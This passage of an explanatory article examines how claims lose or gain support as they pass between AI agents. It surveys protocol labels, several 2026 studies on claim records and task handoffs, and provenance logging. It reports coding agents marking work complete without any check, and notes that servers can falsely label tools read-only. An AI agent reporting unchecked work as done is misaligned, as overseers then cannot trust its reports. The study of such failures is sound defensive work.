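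The labels on tools have the same weakness. They cover things like whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it, and none marks a tool as a language model. Software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A client has the same problem with a support status from an unknown server.

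Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still treated it as an open question whether tool results should carry such labels. In late November, the proposal was not among those listed as accepted or final in the protocol's index. Even if the maintainers adopt it, a "trusted" label will not mean that a claim is well supported, because a company can completely trust its own log-reading agent and still receive a guess from it.

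Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that give tasks to one another. It calls the product of a task an artifact. Google Cloud's *Artifact* lists an artifact's fields as an identifier, a name, a description, the content, optional metadata and a list of extensions. No field is specifically for source or confidence, but the metadata could hold a claim record. An agent can also declare which extensions it supports, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, so two companies could define a claim-record extension without waiting for a new version of A2A.

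Such an extension would be more useful in A2A than in most single-company systems. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The receiver may therefore be unable to inspect the sender's work, and may be able to get only a record.

### A test of claim records

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Zijia Cao and Hanqing Dou, contains the most direct test of claim records. They used claims from FEVER, a dataset for testing fact-checking software, that were labelled "not enough info", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent wrote a summary for the next. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 500 claims, each run three times.

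Cao and Dou used five small open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3. Some chains used one model in all five places, while the mixed chain always used the five models in that order. In text-only chains, an agent saw only the previous agent's summary. When a chain used records, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of them in a structured format.

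Another language model applied the two-way entailment test described earlier. If the text entails the claim but the claim doesn't entail the text, the text has added something, and if only the claim entails the text, the text has left something out. Cao and Dou also split each text into statements and counted those that neither the claim nor the available evidence supported. The table gives percentages after the fifth agent.

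| Final text | One model: text only | One model: records | Mixed models: text only | Mixed models: records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the claim | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Adds to the claim | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Keeps only part of it | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicts it | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Loses it | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |
| Average share of unsupported statements | 31.1 | 2.1 | 59.0 | 2.9 |

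The differences are far too large to be noise. Of the 37 points lost in the one-model chains, 25 were lost at the first agent. Most of the damage in the chains of Belem and colleagues also came early.

The mixed chain did worse with text alone, but mixing may not be the cause. The largest drop, from 79.27% to 41.60%, came at the handoff from Llama to Mistral. The models also differed before any mixing. Qwen, the first model in the mixed chain, preserved the meaning of 93.53% of claims. The average for all five models in first place was 74.73%, so the other four averaged about 70%. A different order or choice of models could have given a very different result.

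### What the test leaves open

The agents with records probably copied the claim. In the mixed chain, every text from the first three agents kept its meaning, none added a statement, and the measured distance from the original was 0.000. Copying protects a claim well, but ordinary software can do it without a model. A summarising agent often has to merge twenty findings into a paragraph, and this test doesn't show whether the records would stay intact when it does.

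Cao and Dou changed both the information and the format at once. An agent that must fill in a claim field may copy the claim even if the other fields are empty. Running the chain with the same format but no status, source or evidence would show how much of the benefit comes from the format. Cao and Dou recommend testing the parts of the record separately.

The instruction may also have made the text-only chains worse. It asked every agent for a "concise verified summary", although nobody verified anything. A model might respond by adding details from its training data or correcting claims that conflict with that data. In the chains with records, agents also had a field showing that the claim lacked support, which might have discouraged such changes. Some of the contradictions in the text-only chains could be accurate corrections, because a claim labeled "not enough info" may be false.

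Cao and Dou didn't measure expressed certainty, which is the main gap for studying confidence laundering. An agent that passes on an unsupported claim word for word, as a "verified summary", gets full marks for meaning, while a careful agent that adds "this has not been confirmed" may lose marks for changing the text. With records, the careful agent can put that warning in the status field and leave the claim unchanged, so part of the improvement may come only from where agents put the warning. No agent had to act on a claim, so the test can't show whether records lead to better decisions.

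All the claims had the same label in FEVER, so the correct support status was presumably the same every time, and an agent could have preserved it by always writing "unsupported". A pipeline needs agents that track each claim's status separately, which is harder.

A record counted as preserved if it was in the right format and its status, source, evidence and history were all correct for that stage. In the mixed chain, the five agents preserved 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93% of records. Cao and Dou compared each agent's output with the information it had received at that stage, not with the original record, so the rise to 99.93% does not show that the fifth agent restored lost information. At most 64.60% of the mixed chains can have had a complete record at every stage.

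In the one-model chains, the lowest figure was 84.32%, at the second agent, so at most 84.32% can have stayed complete throughout. If failures at different stages were independent, the share would be about 60%. The same models probably failed repeatedly, so the true share is likely between the two.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by having software attach the source, evidence and history to whatever the model writes, instead of asking the model to copy the record. The model would be able to change only the text, and the software could reject a change of status unless the history shows new evidence.

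### Passing on originals or the full history

A simpler approach is to give the next agent the original material. In 2025, Anthropic advised developers to let subagents save their work outside the conversation and pass the main agent a reference to it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers to share an agent's full history, not just its messages.

Original sources have an advantage over a record because they contain details that nobody thought to write down, but they help only if someone reads them. If the repair agent receives a link to ten thousand log lines and a note that begins "Cause: configuration change", it may never open the link.

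*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to hand over unfinished work. In 739 invented tasks, one of six models took over from GPT-5. The new model received the full conversation history, only the most recent part of it, or a structured list of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The recent part and the list were the same length. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the new model met every requirement.

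| Receiving model | Recent conversation | Structured list | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 |

Every model did best with the full history, but the models still missed at least one requirement in roughly half of the tasks. Giving GPT-5.4 the correct state of the task directly raised its success rate from 57.9% to 85.3%. So even a model with all the information can fail, because it must still work out which parts are current.

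Li and colleagues kept tasks that needed earlier information and that a model could do with enough context, which probably favours the full history. The structured list's lead over the recent conversation also depends on the scoring. When the team added a requirement to report an order's status correctly, the list fell behind for all five models other than GPT-5.4, though four of those differences could be due to chance.

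GPT-5.4 did worst with an ordinary written summary, meeting every requirement in 42.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the recent conversation. Some summaries had been cut off to fit the length limit, and the model that wrote the structured lists had extra information for some tasks. In the 429 tasks without these problems, the structured list still scored about three points out of 100 higher than the written summary.

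In 300 other tasks, models had to find the code relevant to a software fault. All six did better with the structured list, especially when the conversation had moved on from the relevant file. On average, the list still named 93.0% of the relevant files that the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the recent conversation. This fits the outage example, where the most useful part of the first note was the name of the logs that nobody had read.

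These lists describe the state of a task rather than the support for each claim, so they aren't claim records. The results still suggest combining a short structured record with links to the originals.

### False and outdated labels

A record of a claim's support is only as reliable as whoever fills it in. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 coding sessions from one engineer's computer. After editing files, the agents marked 322 to-do items as complete, and in 57.8% of these cases no check of the work had been run between the edit and the mark. If a claim record had automatically converted "complete" to "verified", more than half of those labels would have been unjustified, even if the work was correct.

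The proposed system, Soei, treats an agent's report as a claim until a separate check supports it. It ranks evidence, from lowest to highest, as unknown, inferred, observed, reported or verified, except that an observation outranks a report for statements about the world. The "verified" label requires a successful check after the last edit, and any later change removes it. Timing matters because agents often return to old work. When one session used a file that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days.

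Software can also create a false record by logging an action before it is confirmed. Of the 3,548 edits that agents requested in these sessions, 40 never succeeded. A program that logged each request as a completed edit would have recorded those 40 incorrectly. Soei avoids this error by waiting for confirmation before it records an edit as complete.

In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes grading the agents as well as the claims. The idea comes from the study of hadith, reports about the words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. Medieval scholars attached the full chain of narrators to each report, graded every narrator's honesty and precision, and downgraded chains with a gap. They also judged the content separately, because a report with a sound chain could still have a faulty text.

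Under Raja's version, a chain gets the grade of its least reliable member unless independent chains support the same claim. This rule is easy to apply, but unlike Laplace's formula, it ignores the chain's length. If all the agents are equally reliable, a chain of twenty handoffs gets the same grade as a chain with one handoff.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. It held back every claim whose chain included a rejected narrator, which the rule practically guarantees. Setting the grades was harder, and the system worked out the correct grade from past errors for only three of four narrators. It missed the one with the highest error rate because that narrator appeared too rarely in the grading data. A newly added agent would pose the same problem. With the standard content check, Raja couldn't get the system to accept more than 4.8% of the claims, so a comparison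 with a simpler method remained inconclusive.

### Length and privacy

The memory note in the outage example has three words, and its full record has several dozen. A report with a hundred claims would need a hundred records, and each handoff would lengthen every record. The software can keep the records in a database and pass only their identifiers. But support status should stay with the text, because an agent that sees an unqualified statement may not look up its status.

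Passing full histories between agents increases the privacy risk. Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 entries that appeared to contain passwords or other credentials, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Almost half were in the agents' own messages, and nearly all the rest were in what agents sent to tools. Only 208 were high-confidence matches, and these came from five distinct credentials, so the total overstates how many secrets leaked. Even one leaked credential is serious if the next agent belongs to another company.

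Soei stores no messages or file contents. Its records took up 20% as much space as the original logs, and a search for credentials in them found none. Each entry also includes a code calculated from the one before, so later changes can be detected, but the code doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Because the contents are left out, an engineer can see that a check ran after the last edit but can't read the error message that led an agent to blame the configuration change. A company could keep the sensitive originals in its own store and let only agents with permission open them.

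### Whether receivers use the record

A complete record does no good if the next agent ignores it. In one task from Li and colleagues, the structured list recorded that an agent had already updated a customer's address and that only a final report remained. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and wrote the report, but Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never finished the report.

In 19 tasks where the completed update was clearly visible, the six models repeated it in two of 114 attempts with the structured list and in none with the recent conversation, too few to show that the list caused the mistake. More broadly, the list raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3% but hardly changed how often models respected the limit on updates (95.5% and 95.3%). That rate was already near the maximum, so it had little room to improve.

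An agent might ignore a claim's support status more easily than a completed action, because the status rarely determines what to do next. In Kwon's tests, plain "unverified" labels worked for some models and not at all for others. A claim record at least gives the agent something specific to do, such as reading the database logs.

Developers can also have the software use the record to restrict what agents do. For example, it could block the repair agent from reverting a change while the record marks the cause as only "inferred" and lists unread logs. This would sometimes delay a correct repair while the service is down, so the rule makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.
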